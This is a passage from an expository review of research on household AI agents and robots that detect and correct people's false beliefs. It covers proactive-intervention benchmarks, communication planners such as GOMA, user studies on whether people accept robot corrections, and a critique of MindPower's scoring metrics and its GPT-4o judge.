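*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five services that can watch and talk in real time. Each service saw a scene and decided for itself whether to speak. Some scenes showed a person who could use help, and others showed a danger, such as a child climbing a shelf while a caregiver faces away. In the rest, people were reading, walking past or chatting and needed no help, so any remark counted as an error. The last column applies MindHelper's average to the danger scenes and the scenes where no one needed help.

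| Service | Spoke when someone could use help | Spoke when there was a danger | Spoke when nobody needed anything | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed Realtime | 19% | 24% | 22% | 51 |
| Gemini Live | 18% | 17% | 24% | 46.5 |
| GPT Realtime | 29% | 49% | 66% | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash Realtime | 25% | 31% | 50% | 40.5 |
| MOSS Live | 34% | 20% | 42% | 39 |

Four of the five would have done better by never speaking. Unlike the models on MindHelper, they err in both directions, missing most dangers and interrupting people who are reading. All the danger and no-need scenes were computer-generated, and only 50 were no-need scenes, so the exact figures may not hold in real rooms.

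Feng and colleagues also ended each scene with a spoken question about whether the service should step in. Most services then averaged 2.16 to 2.74 points out of 3 in scenes where nobody needed anything, but only 0.23 to 1.56 in scenes with a danger. The question apparently made them more inclined to say that all was well. Researchers therefore can't rely on a direct question to find out when a service would step in.

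Yang and colleagues tested newer general models on 60 cases with a small robot called Reachy Mini. The robot's instructions covered its general responsibilities but not what would happen. They measured how many seconds early or late the robot intervened, and scored how fully it completed the required help from 0 to 1.

| System | Guidance: timing error, completion | Warnings: timing error, completion | Responding to people's needs: timing error, completion |
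|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.56 s, 0.759 | 4.08 s, 0.712 | 11.06 s, 0.676 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.50 s, 0.821 | 1.62 s, 0.827 | 9.15 s, 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.29 s, 0.480 | 21.39 s, 0.326 | 10.09 s, 0.189 |
| ProAgent | 1.28 s, 0.910 | 1.26 s, 0.893 | 1.98 s, 0.849 |

The researchers built ProAgent themselves. The general models often complete the help, but their timing is off by several seconds. The timing error doesn't distinguish acting too early from acting too late, though slow replies probably explain some of it. In a separate test on recorded video, GPT-6, Gemini and Claude took about 15 to 20 seconds on average to produce their first words, partly because of network delays. Alice could give up on the table and open the fridge herself in that time.

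Like MindClaw, ProAgent uses a small model to decide when to act and a larger one to respond. Yang and colleagues isolated the small model's effect better than Zhang and colleagues did for MindClaw's trigger, because they kept the larger model fixed and compared the small one before and after training. On recorded video, with the system told what kind of help to give, training raised F1 from 30.49% to 42.43% and cut unwarranted responses from 0.70 to 0.04 per minute. When the system was told only its general responsibilities, which is closer to a household agent's position, F1 rose from 28.72% to 33.45%.

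## Choosing a correction, and whether people accept it

Once an agent has decided that Alice needs help, it still has to choose what to do. In MindHelper, Zhang and colleagues have it fetch the apple for her once she is stuck. It has other options, and they leave her knowing different things:

| Response | Does Alice get the apple? | What does she believe afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring it to her | Yes | It is in her hand, but she may not know where it was |
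| Say it is in the fridge | Yes, if she believes this and can open the fridge | It is in the fridge, if she believes the agent |
| Point at the fridge | Yes, if she understands the gesture | Probably that it is in the fridge |
| Say only that it has moved | Not yet | It isn't on the table, location unknown |
| Ask what she is looking for | Not yet | No change |
| Do nothing | Only if she finds it herself | She learns that the table is empty when she looks |
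| Put it back on the table before she gets there | Yes | It is on the table, which is true again |

The last option comes from *Where is My Favourite Toy?* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2024), which simulated a robot tidying two playrooms. One person puts a skate in a storeroom and goes for a walk. A second person takes the skate and leaves a ball in its place. When the first person comes back for the skate, the robot can explain that someone is using it, or ask the second person to swap it for the ball and then deliver the skate to the first person. The robot can also return toys to their original places so that nobody forms a false belief. The simulated people followed scripted paths, so the study demonstrates the options but doesn't show which ones real people would prefer.

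Putting the apple back makes Alice's belief true without changing her mind. It also makes David's belief false, since he thinks the apple is in the fridge.

### Getting the object and learning the truth

A correction can have two good outcomes. The goal outcome is that the person gets the object, and the belief outcome is that the person's belief becomes true. Either can happen without the other.

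Suppose the agent meets Alice at the door and gives her a different apple. She has what she came for, but still thinks the first apple is on the table. Even if the agent brings her the original apple, she might learn only that the apple is now in her hand. If David put all the fruit in the fridge, she will still go to the table for a pear tomorrow.

A false belief can cause problems later if a robot helps without correcting it. In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe someone baking a cake who reaches for salt, thinking it is sugar, because a flatmate has mixed up two similar containers. A robot could save the cake by silently passing the right container, but unless it also mentions the mix-up, the baker may put salt in their next cup of tea.

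Sometimes a robot can help a person finish a task without correcting them. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) gives an example in which a robot fetches a container while a person fetches a drink. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks any combination will do. If the person chooses first, the robot can just fetch the matching container. If the robot has to go first, it needs to explain the rule or announce a plan, such as making coffee. The paper's planner simulates several steps ahead to choose between adapting, explaining, announcing and asking.

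The agent can also correct Alice's belief without giving her the apple, for example if David has eaten it.

A test that checks only whether the object reached the person measures the goal outcome. To also measure the belief outcome, an experimenter could have David move a pear along with the apple and later send Alice to get the pear. If she goes to the table, the agent helped her without correcting her belief about where the fruit was. A test would also need to give the agent credit for speaking, which some tests don't.

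### When the agent shouldn't correct the person

Suppose David has hidden Alice's birthday present in a cupboard where she thinks there are only towels. He wants her to keep this false belief until her birthday. If she heads for the cupboard to get a towel, the agent can bring her one, which achieves the goal outcome while deliberately avoiding the belief outcome.

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests household robots on secrets like this. It has 750 scored episodes set in six simulated weeks of home life. In one, Theo asks the robot not to tell his fiancée Aria about a surprise wedding slideshow, and Aria later asks about it. The robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. This is hard because even refusing to answer could make Aria suspicious.

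The frontier models that Kim and colleagues tested did worst in the week centred on requests affecting several people, in which, for example, two housemates hide a gift from a third. Across the test, the models generally recalled earlier events well but were weaker at reasoning about what others believed. A model may therefore recall that the slideshow is a secret but fail to infer what Aria would learn from its answer.

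Another test covers secrets that nobody has asked the agent to keep. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed models a video of someone hiding an item, such as a present on a desk, with dialogue that made clear it was private. A third person who didn't know about the item then made an innocent request, such as moving everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model had to pick all the suitable actions from a list of three, where two were suitable and one disturbed the hidden item. The best of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked exactly the two suitable actions in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for guessing. The list made this easier than a real request, where the agent would have to think of a way to do the task without touching the present.

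In other cases, the agent should correct the belief but refuse the request. In a LUDIUS safety episode, a child named Lily sees a cup of wine, thinks it is juice and asks for some. The robot can tell her the cup holds wine, but it passes only if it also moves the cup out of her reach.

Because of these cases, any rule for correcting false beliefs has to make the agent first consider whether someone has a good reason for Alice not to know, and whether she should have what she is looking for.

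### How planners choose what to say

#### Correcting only what affects the task

In *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024) built a planner for a robot and a person who share a task but are sometimes apart. It works out in advance what each of them might do and what the person will believe at each point. It then compares the next steps that make sense given the facts with those that make sense given the person's beliefs. It plans to communicate only the facts that make these steps differ, and leaves other false beliefs uncorrected.

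Under this rule, the robot would tell Alice about the apple if she had come for it, but not if she had come to water the plants.

The planner also handles people who know they don't know something. In the main example, a robot and a person have to put cubes into two opaque boxes, with cubes from different tables in separate boxes. A red cube is on the main table and a white one is on another table.

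1. The person goes to fetch the white cube, and the robot puts the red cube in box 1.
2. The planner lists where the person might think the red cube is: still on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2.
3. The person comes back and can see that it is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand. Only the two boxes are left.
4. The person needs an empty box for the white cube but doesn't know which one is empty. The robot can say that box 2 is empty, or wait for the person to ask.

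If the boxes were transparent, the robot wouldn't need to speak. It can also show the person where the red cube is. If it still has a second cube from the main table to put away, it can wait until the person is watching and then place that cube in box 1, which reveals that the red one must be there too. A kitchen agent could similarly wait for Alice to come in before putting the rest of the fruit in the fridge.

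Shekhar and colleagues ran the planner on nine problems, without human participants. It planned to communicate in three problems with opaque boxes and three cooking tasks, but not in the three problems with transparent boxes. The plans took between 9 seconds and about 3.5 hours to compute. The slowest problem had three cubes, opaque boxes and up to four robot actions while the person was away. Each unseen action multiplies the possibilities the person might consider, so the method suits short absences better than long ones, such as a day at work.

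#### Measuring how much a message changes the person's plan

Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, give each possible message a score. The agent first estimates the person's goal and beliefs, then predicts what the person would do with and without the message. Its score for sharing a fact *s* is:

R(share *s*) = KL(π_after ‖ π_before) − C

Here π_before gives the probability of each action the person might take next, π_after gives those probabilities once the person knows the fact, and C is the cost of speaking. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

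KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Saying nothing scores zero, so the agent speaks only if some message scores above zero, and it picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of going to the table and a 10% chance of going to the fridge, and that hearing where the apple is would reverse these figures. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. The agent should tell her if speaking costs less than that. A remark about clean forks in the dishwasher wouldn't change where she goes, so its divergence is zero and the agent should keep it to itself. (The probabilities are invented.)

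The agent scores questions the same way, by how much the answer might change its own plan. If the agent is laying the table and Alice probably knows where the plates are, asking her could be worth the interruption.

The formula measures how much a correction changes the person's plan, not how much it helps. Telling Alice that the apple is on a counter one metre from the table could score as highly as telling her it is in the garage, although the second correction would save her far more time.

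Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in VirtualHome and in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, mostly with simulated partners. In VirtualHome, where the agent might see its partner open the fridge and mention that the plates are on the coffee table, tasks took an average of 20 steps, a 56% speedup over one person working alone. Some of this gain came from having a second pair of hands. The Overcooked results separate out the effect of communication better:

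| Assistant in Overcooked | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| GOMA | 58.06 |
| No communication | 65.05 |
| Regular updates and questions | 72.00 |

The overall measure combines the steps taken, the messages sent and a penalty for food that went cold. By this measure, an assistant that talked on a fixed schedule did worse than a silent one.

Twelve people also tried the assistants in VirtualHome. They finished fastest with GOMA and rated it the most helpful. Another assistant shared facts chosen at random from those the person didn't know. Participants soon stopped reading its messages, so it helped no more than a silent assistant. Needless corrections therefore take a few seconds each and may also lead people to miss a useful one later.

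#### Letting the person disagree

The previous two planners treat the robot's information as correct, but a household robot will sometimes be wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on a wheelchair with a robot arm. "Model reconciliation" means finding where the robot's understanding of the world differs from the person's and resolving the differences.

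The person starts by asking why the robot can't do something, such as pick up a purple mug. A language model extracts the object and the action from the question and then checks the robot's records in order:

1. If the robot has no entry for that kind of object, it tells the person so.
2. If it can already do the action, it says that too.
3. If it knows the kind of object but hasn't detected one nearby, it says it can't see one.
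4. If something is blocking the action, it names the obstacle. Otherwise, it says that it hasn't learned the action.

The person can accept the explanation or object to it. If the robot says it can't put something in the microwave because the door is closed, and the person replies that the door is open, the robot changes its record. If the person says a missing object is right there, the robot can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

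Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 example conversations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to detect an object, 78.8% of blocked actions and 78.1% of the cases where it had to suggest a movement. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the score for blocked actions to 92.4%. One of the researchers and the language model that wrote the answers graded them, and the team did not run a user study.

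This approach suits an agent that has lost track of the apple. If it tells Alice that the apple is in the fridge and she says she has just looked there, the agent should stop insisting. But Alice could have overlooked the apple behind the milk, and the agent would then replace a correct record with a wrong one. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) likewise notes that people who correct robots can misremember where an object is. It proposes that the agent choose whether to accept a correction, reject it, check it or ask for clarification. In the kitchen, checking would mean opening the fridge. The method's tests used text and simulated users, so they don't show how people would react to having their corrections checked.

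### The Manchester experiment

GOMA and the planner by Shekhar and colleagues both assume that the person believes what the robot says, so they update their estimate of the person's beliefs as soon as it speaks. Hellou and colleagues tested this assumption in an experiment at the University of Manchester.

The researchers recruited 107 people. Eight took part in a pilot and one was excluded for opening the boxes too early, leaving 98 participants aged 18 to 64. Each participant drew one of six slips of paper showing an order of three colours, which the robot would have to work out. The experimenter then put a red, a green and a blue ball into three boxes while the participant watched, and secretly swapped two of them while the participant was outside the room filling in a questionnaire.

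The participant came back and asked a Pepper robot for the balls in the order on the paper, and Pepper pointed at boxes. If a participant in one group of 50 disagreed with its choice, Pepper explained that they were wrong about where the ball was, and they could accept or reject the correction. When this happened in the other group of 48, Pepper went along with what the participant said. At the end, Pepper announced the order it had worked out, which was wrong if it had relied on the participant's false belief.

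#### How the robot tracked the belief

Pepper used a Bayesian network, which represents a situation as a set of variables and stores how the probability of each depends on others. The network had seven variables. In this example, the balls started in the order red, green, blue, and the experimenter swapped the first two:

| Variable | Possible values | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What the person believes | Six orders of the balls | Red, green, blue |
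| Where the balls are | Six orders | Green, red, blue |
| Ball the person asked for | Red, green or blue | Red |
| Robot's last gesture | Left, middle, right or none | Middle |
| Robot's next action | Point left, middle or right, or correct the belief | Correct the belief |
| Person's reply | Yes or no | No |
| Person's updated belief | Six orders | Red, green, blue |

The probability of any full combination of values is a product with one term for each variable:

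P(x₁, …, x₇) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(x₇ | parents of x₇)

The robot's next action depends directly on the first four variables in the table, called its parents, which can combine in 6 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 432 ways. For each combination, the network stores a probability for each of the four actions. The researchers set these probabilities using simulated interactions that covered every situation they expected the robot to meet.

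The network represents the person's updated belief separately from the correction, so it allows for someone who hears the correction and rejects it. Likewise, when the agent in the apple scene tells Alice where the apple is, it should change her entry in the belief record to "fridge" only if she seems to believe it.

#### What happened

Only 8 of the 50 people accepted the correction. The other 42 rejected it, although Pepper was right.

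Hellou and colleagues expected people to rate the correcting robot more highly, but found no significant difference between the groups on any of eight ratings. Three ratings covered whether the robot considered the person's initial belief, helped them understand what had changed and followed their instructions. The other five were warmth, competence, discomfort, trust in the robot's performance and trust in its morals.

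These results don't rule out a modest difference. Hellou and colleagues report that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. The usual calculation for two groups of this size gives about 0.57 instead, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects. The comparison also provides little evidence about how people rate a robot once they accept its correction, because 84% of the correction group didn't accept it.

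Hellou and colleagues then compared the 8 people who accepted the correction with the 42 who didn't. Those who accepted it rated the robot higher on following instructions and on moral trust, where the difference was about 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Hellou and colleagues suggest that a successful correction may increase moral trust.

That is possible, but people sorted themselves into these subgroups, so the trust may have come first. Someone who already trusts robots is more likely both to accept a correction and to rate the robot well. People who accepted the correction may have rated the robot higher for following instructions simply because they no longer had an instruction for it to resist. With only eight people in the smaller subgroup, one or two unusual answers could also shift its averages considerably.

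#### Why people rejected the correction

Some participants said the correction made them "surprised and suspicious". Others trusted the experimenter more than the robot, Pepper. They had watched the experimenter put the balls in the boxes and had no reason to expect a trick. Several said Pepper would have been more convincing if it had explained what might have happened. One suggested it could say it had seen the experimenter swap the balls during the questionnaire. Those who accepted the correction often said they generally trusted technology or its precision.

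Pepper may have been less persuasive because it explained itself only after the participant had disagreed with it, and people can be reluctant to back down once they have said that someone is wrong. Hellou and colleagues also point out that participants had little time to get used to the robot. They propose first showing people a video of Pepper passing or failing a Sally-Anne test.

Participants also couldn't check the robot's claim by looking in the boxes. In a kitchen, Alice may well open the fridge even if she doubts the agent, because looking takes only a few seconds. The Manchester figure of 16% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would act on a similar correction at home. It does show that a planner can't assume people will believe a robot just because it is right.

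### Robots that people did believe

People were much more willing to follow a robot in *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 176 people a video of a robot reminding a user to take medication at 4 p.m., although the user remembered the time as 5 p.m. Participants imagined themselves as the user, and 113 (64%) said they would have taken the medication at 4, while 53 said 5 and the rest gave other answers.

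The choice depended on how they explained the disagreement:

| Most likely explanation | Participants | Would follow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 87% |
| The clocks or time zone had changed | 16 | 63% |
| The robot had a fault or wrong information | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else had changed the information | 35 | 34% |

The researchers consider this a sign of overtrust. About a third of the people who suspected that someone had changed the schedule would still have followed it. Acceptance is a good result only if the robot is right, because the same willingness to follow it that would help Alice find her apple could lead someone to take medication at the wrong time.

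The study also tested whether an explanation helps, as the Manchester participants had suggested. For half the participants, the robot gave details and system records when the user questioned the time. In this group, 59% followed the robot, compared with 69% of those who got no explanation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The explanation did change whom people blamed. It mentioned a family sharing account, and many concluded that someone else in the household had edited the schedule. An explanation that reveals a doubtful source can reasonably make people more sceptical. Alice would have a better reason to believe an agent that said, "I saw David put it in the fridge."

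Explanations may have helped more in *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (Andriella, Falcone and Rossi, 2024). At a technology fair, 56 people played a game of finding matching pairs of cards while a robot gave hints. For half of them, the robot based its hints for the first card on which cards the player had already seen, and explained why. For example, it might say that the player had seen one shark several times, then say where the other was. These players followed 92% of the hints, compared with 86% in the other group.

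Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that the difference might come from the extra explanation rather than the robot tracking what the player had seen. They also ran many comparisons without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive. The high rates in both groups are more informative here. Players who had forgotten where a card was had little reason to reject a hint, and they could check the hint by turning the card over.

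The three studies differ in too many ways to compare their figures directly. The Manchester participants clearly remembered something they had just watched. The people in the medication study imagined someone else's memory, and the card players often had no firm belief. People probably resist a correction more when they are surer of what they saw. That is a problem for false-belief correction, because Alice put the apple on the table herself and has no reason to doubt that it is still there.

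### Fetch it or say where it is?

The chance of being believed affects whether the agent should fetch the apple or just tell Alice where it is. Suppose that fetching it takes 40 seconds. Telling her takes 5 seconds, after which she needs another 15 seconds to get the apple if she believes the agent. If she doesn't, she searches for 90 seconds before she finds it in the fridge. These figures are invented. If *p* is the chance that she believes the agent, the average time until she has the apple is:

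5 + 15p + 90(1 − p) = 95 − 75p

Telling is faster than fetching if this is less than 40 seconds:

95 − 75p < 40, so p > 55/75, or about 73%

The acceptance rates from the three studies give an idea of how much this matters, although none of them measured how often people believe a robot about an apple:

| Chance of being believed | Average time if the agent tells her | Faster choice |
|---|---|---|
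| 16% (Manchester) | 83 seconds | Fetch |
| 64% (medication videos) | 47 seconds | Fetch |
| 73% | 40 seconds | Equal |
| 92% (explained card hints) | 26 seconds | Tell |

The result depends heavily on what Alice does if she doubts the agent. If she would search for only 45 seconds before trying the fridge, telling her is faster than fetching the apple whenever the chance of being believed is above 33%. The agent could also open the fridge and show her the apple. If that took 30 seconds in total and always convinced her, it would be faster than fetching, and faster than telling her unless the chance of being believed was above 87%.

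So far, the calculation counts only the goal outcome. Suppose knowing about the fridge would also save Alice 30 seconds tomorrow, when she comes back for a pear. If the agent tells her where the apple is, she gets this benefit even if she doesn't believe the agent, because she eventually finds the apple in the fridge. She misses the benefit if the agent silently brings her the apple. Telling her is then better than silently fetching the apple whenever the chance that she believes the agent is above 33%.

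But the agent can also bring her the apple and say where it was. This takes 45 seconds and should save her the same 30 seconds tomorrow, since she has little reason to doubt an agent that has just handed her the apple. Telling her without fetching the apple is then better only if the chance that she believes the agent is above 67%.

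## Scoring the agent's response, and what models scored

MindPower has one reference answer per scene, and in the apple scene the agent fetches the apple. An agent that tells Alice where the apple is may correct her belief just as well, but its score depends on how closely it matches an answer that does something else. Zhang and colleagues score the layers of an answer in different ways:

| Part of the answer | Measure | What it compares |
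|---|---|---|
| Perception, belief, desire, intention and decision | BERTScore and Sentence Transformer similarity | The model's text and the reference text |
| Action | SR ("success rate") and AC ("action correctness") | The model's commands and the reference commands |
| All the layers together | BPC ("BDI and perspective consistency") | GPT-4o's rating of the answer against the reference |

SR measures only how similar two lists are. Despite its name, it isn't the share of scenes in which the agent succeeds, because nobody runs the commands in MindPower.

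BERTScore pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using a language model's numerical representations. A Sentence Transformer turns each whole text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Both score paraphrases highly, which suits free text, but they are poor at checking who believes what. "Alice thinks the apple is on the table, but it is in the fridge" and "Alice thinks the apple is in the fridge, but it is on the table" contain the same words. If the first sentence is correct, the second is wrong about both Alice's belief and the apple's location, yet both measures would probably rate the two as very similar.

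### Matching the commands

SR uses ROUGE, a family of measures for judging computer-written summaries. *ROUGE* (2004) describes them as counts of the units, such as words and word sequences, that a summary shares with ideal summaries written by people. Zhang and colleagues combine three of them:

SR = (2R₁ + 3R₂ + 5R_L) / 10

R₁ counts matching single units, R₂ counts matching pairs of neighbouring units, and R_L uses the longest series of units that appears in the same order in both lists, even with gaps. AC is simpler. If A is the set of the agent's actions and G the set of reference actions, then:

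AC = |A ∩ G| / |G|

This is the share of the reference actions that the agent also lists, in any order.

The examples below treat each whole command, such as *open(fridge)*, as one unit and compute each ROUGE score as an F1. If *m* units match and the two lists contain *a* and *g* units, F1 is 2m / (a + g). Zhang and colleagues don't specify this choice for SR. Using recall alone over whole commands would not fit their results, because SR could then exceed AC only in scenes with repeated commands, and SR is slightly higher than AC in four of their results.

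The reference for the apple scene is:

*walk(fridge), open(fridge), pick(apple), walk(Alice)*

Suppose the agent brings milk instead:

*walk(fridge), open(fridge), pick(milk), walk(Alice)*

1. Three of the four commands match, so R₁ = 2 · 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75.
2. Each list has three neighbouring pairs, but only the pair *walk(fridge), open(fridge)* appears in both, so R₂ = 2 · 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33.
3. The three matching commands are in the same order, so R_L = 0.75.
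4. SR = (2 · 0.75 + 3 · 0.33 + 5 · 0.75) / 10 = 0.625, or 62.5 on a scale of 100. AC is 3/4, or 75.

If the agent walks to Alice and correctly tells her that the apple is in the fridge, one of its two commands matches, so R₁ and R_L are both 2 · 1 / (2 + 4) = 0.33, and R₂ is zero. SR is about 23 and AC is 25. This response scores much lower than bringing her the wrong item.

Other answers produce equally strange results:

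| What the agent does | SR | AC | Does it help Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference exactly | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Takes the apple out, drops it, then walks to Alice | 79 | 100 | No |
| Takes the apple out, closes the fridge, walks to Alice and gives her the apple | 71 | 100 | Yes |
| Brings milk | 62.5 | 75 | No |
| Lists the reference commands in reverse order | 32.5 | 100 | No |
| Walks to Alice and does nothing | 28 | 25 | No |
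| Walks to Alice and tells her where the apple is | 23 | 25 | Yes |

Closing the fridge and handing over the apple lowers SR by 29 points because the reference does neither. The solved example in the prompt does both, so a model that copies it loses points. An agent that walks to Alice and does nothing more gets a higher SR than one that then corrects her aloud, because the correction counts as an extra command that doesn't match the reference.

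The scoring can penalize a synonym as heavily as a mistake. If the agent writes *grab(apple)* instead of *pick(apple)* and nobody converts one verb to the other, it gets the same scores as it would for bringing milk. Zhang and colleagues have a program that makes such conversions, but they describe using it for training, not for the test scores.

The formula also handles very short answers badly. In scenes where the camera didn't show the object's new location, the reference answer only reminds the person that the object has moved. If the annotators recorded this as a single action, there are no pairs to match. Counting R₂ as zero would then limit even a perfect answer to an SR of 70.

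### GPT-4o as a judge

For the BPC score, GPT-4o compares an answer with the reference layer by layer and gives it a mark from 0 to 10. It also looks for contradictions between the layers and checks whether the plan would help the person. A mark of 10 means every layer matches the reference, 8 or 9 means minor differences, and 6 or 7 means only a partial match.

This score is more lenient than SR toward an agent that tells the person where an object is. Zhang and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to accept such a statement, although it may note that the person needs more help. GPT-4o should also mark down a decision involving milk, since that would no longer lead to the outcome in the reference. Merely asking Alice whether she needs help still counts as incorrect.

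A separate judge prompt produces a "robot-centric" score, meant to show whether a model uses what each person does instead of guessing from the room. The score is the sum of GPT-4o's answers to four questions, each marked 1 or 0. One question is whether the agent's actions help the person "rather than simply asking questions", so an agent that asks Alice what she is looking for can lose a point on this score too.

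Two of the other questions seem to be worded backwards. One is whether the model focuses on general scene details instead of people's actions, and the other is whether it relies heavily on the environment. If 1 means yes, a model gains a point for each of these faults. GPT-4o may have scored them as Zhang and colleagues intended, but the wording makes it hard to trust the robot-centric results, which put the open models well below people.

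### What people and models scored

Nine trained participants watched the videos and wrote down their reasoning, decisions and actions. The table compares their scores with those of some of the models. The two text columns give Sentence Transformer similarity. Every score except the judge's is out of 100.

| Who answered | Belief text | Decision text | SR | AC | Judge (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
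| People | 61.81 | 56.66 | 19.37 | 26.26 | 8.19 |
| GPT-4o | 39.47 | 34.35 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 8.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.79 | 33.87 | 2.08 | 2.54 | 8.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.64 | 34.57 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 8.72 |
| Video-R1 | 34.58 | 30.33 | 1.43 | 1.72 | 6.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 29.21 | 23.79 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 6.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained by Zhang and colleagues | 46.49 | 47.12 | 11.75 | 15.40 | 8.87 |

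The general models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures don't show what current ones can do.

A fifth of the 590 scenes is 118. If AC is an average over those 118 scenes, GPT-4o's score of 2.91 is equivalent to matching every reference action in about three and a half scenes and none in the rest. By the same measure, the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro is less than half a scene, and the two models rank in the opposite order on SR. The difference between either of them and the trained model is much larger, at about 15 scenes.

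#### Why people scored so low

The nine adults matched only about a quarter of the reference actions. Working out how to help someone find an apple should be easy for an adult, so they presumably wrote sensible plans that differed from the reference in wording, detail or the kind of help.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how easily this happens. A man in a wheelchair can't reach something on the kitchen counter. In both their trained model's answer and the reference, the robot fetches it and gives it to him, but one calls it a cup and the other a glass, and one includes an extra command for reaching, so comparing whole commands gives an SR of only about 31. In the untrained Qwen2.5-VL's answer, the man is hungry or thirsty and the robot just walks to the counter. That answer still scores 28, because walking to the counter is also the first step in the reference.

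The names of people cause a similar problem. The reference and the trained model both use "the owner" for the man, but GPT-4o uses "the man", so a command to walk to him would not match the reference. A model can learn to write "owner" from the training scenes, but not from a silent video of a man. A silent video also doesn't show that the woman looking for an apple is called Alice.

A model's score also depends on which verbs it uses. The prompt gives a few sample commands followed by "etc.", not the full list that the annotators used. One of the samples is *next_to*, but the solved examples use *walk* instead. Video-ChatGPT, LLaVA-OV-8B and one version of InternVL3.5-8B scored zero on both SR and AC, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to commands such as *identify()* and *scan()* that the simulators can't run. Using such commands is a real fault in a plan, but a model could do so and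 still understand what Alice believes.

It is therefore better to compare the models' scores with the human scores than with 100. The trained model reached about 59% of the human AC, and GPT-4o reached 11%. These ratios still reflect both understanding of the scene and knowledge of how the annotators write, and the trained model had seen hundreds of the annotators' answers.

People also did poorly on a robot-planning test that compares plans with a reference. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people averaged 54.5 on plans for long tasks, compared with 70.9 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored higher, 73.7, when it wasn't given the images of the scene. The written instructions contain much of what a planner needs, and models may be better than people at producing plans in the expected format. Another model, Gemini, drafted the annotations before people corrected them, which could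 also favour plans written by models.

#### When the judge prefers models

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people clearly outperformed all the models, but their judge scored people below both Gemini models and the trained model. Yet people matched about ten times as many reference actions as Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 times as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge gave GPT-4o an average of 8.05, which on its scale means that the answers differed from the reference only in minor ways. Measured by AC, however, GPT-4o's actions had almost nothing in common with the reference actions.

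GPT-4o may simply be biased toward text written by models. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found this kind of bias with short stories. People and a language model rated 100 stories by human writers and 100 by five language models, without being told who wrote them. On a five-point scale, people gave the two groups similar scores for creativity, 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. The language model rated the AI stories significantly higher than the human ones on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story full marks for creativity.

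Not every judge shows this bias. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested whether a language model would rate documents as more relevant to a search after another model had rewritten them, and found no strong preference for the rewritten versions. Relevance is a narrower question than quality, so style may have influenced the ratings less. The BPC scoring task falls between judging relevance and judging quality, because GPT-4o compares the response with a reference but also rates how complete and coherent the reasoning is.

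People may also have lost marks for brevity. Someone who sees that Alice wants the apple may write "get the apple from the fridge" and leave out how that follows from her belief, whereas a model usually writes out every step of the reasoning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a language model expand the participants' notes without changing the content, then having GPT-4o mark them again. Having people mark a sample of answers without knowing who wrote them would also help.

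The two text measures also give different results when people are compared with the trained model. By Sentence Transformer similarity, people score higher on belief, desire, intention and decision. By BERTScore, the trained model scores higher on all of these except intention, with 49.14 on belief compared with 47.65 for people. A model trained on the annotators' sentences can learn to reproduce their phrasing, so a small lead in BERTScore, which measures word similarity, isn't evidence that it understands beliefs better than people do.

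#### Results by task

Zhang and colleagues also compare people and models separately on false-belief correction and on implicit goals. People outscored both the closed and the open models on each task. Zhang and colleagues show these results only in charts without printed numbers, so it is difficult to tell how much harder one task was than the other.

On scenes with dialogue, the open models improved noticeably and in some cases scored higher than people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models show strong theory of mind only when beliefs and goals are explicit in the language. That may be right, but the scenes with dialogue also differ from the others in plot and in what the person needs. If someone says they would like some water, a model can identify the object without recognising anything in the video, and its answer will probably share more words with the reference. A random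 fifth of the scenes would contain only about 17 with dialogue.

The dialogue result is weak evidence about false-belief correction because the dialogue scenes are about implicit goals. A fairer test would present the apple scene once as a silent video and once with a written account of who moved the apple and who was in the room. If a model did better with the written account, its main problem would be recognising the events rather than working out what Alice believes.

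#### Results by prompt

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o with three prompts to see whether writing out the six layers helped:

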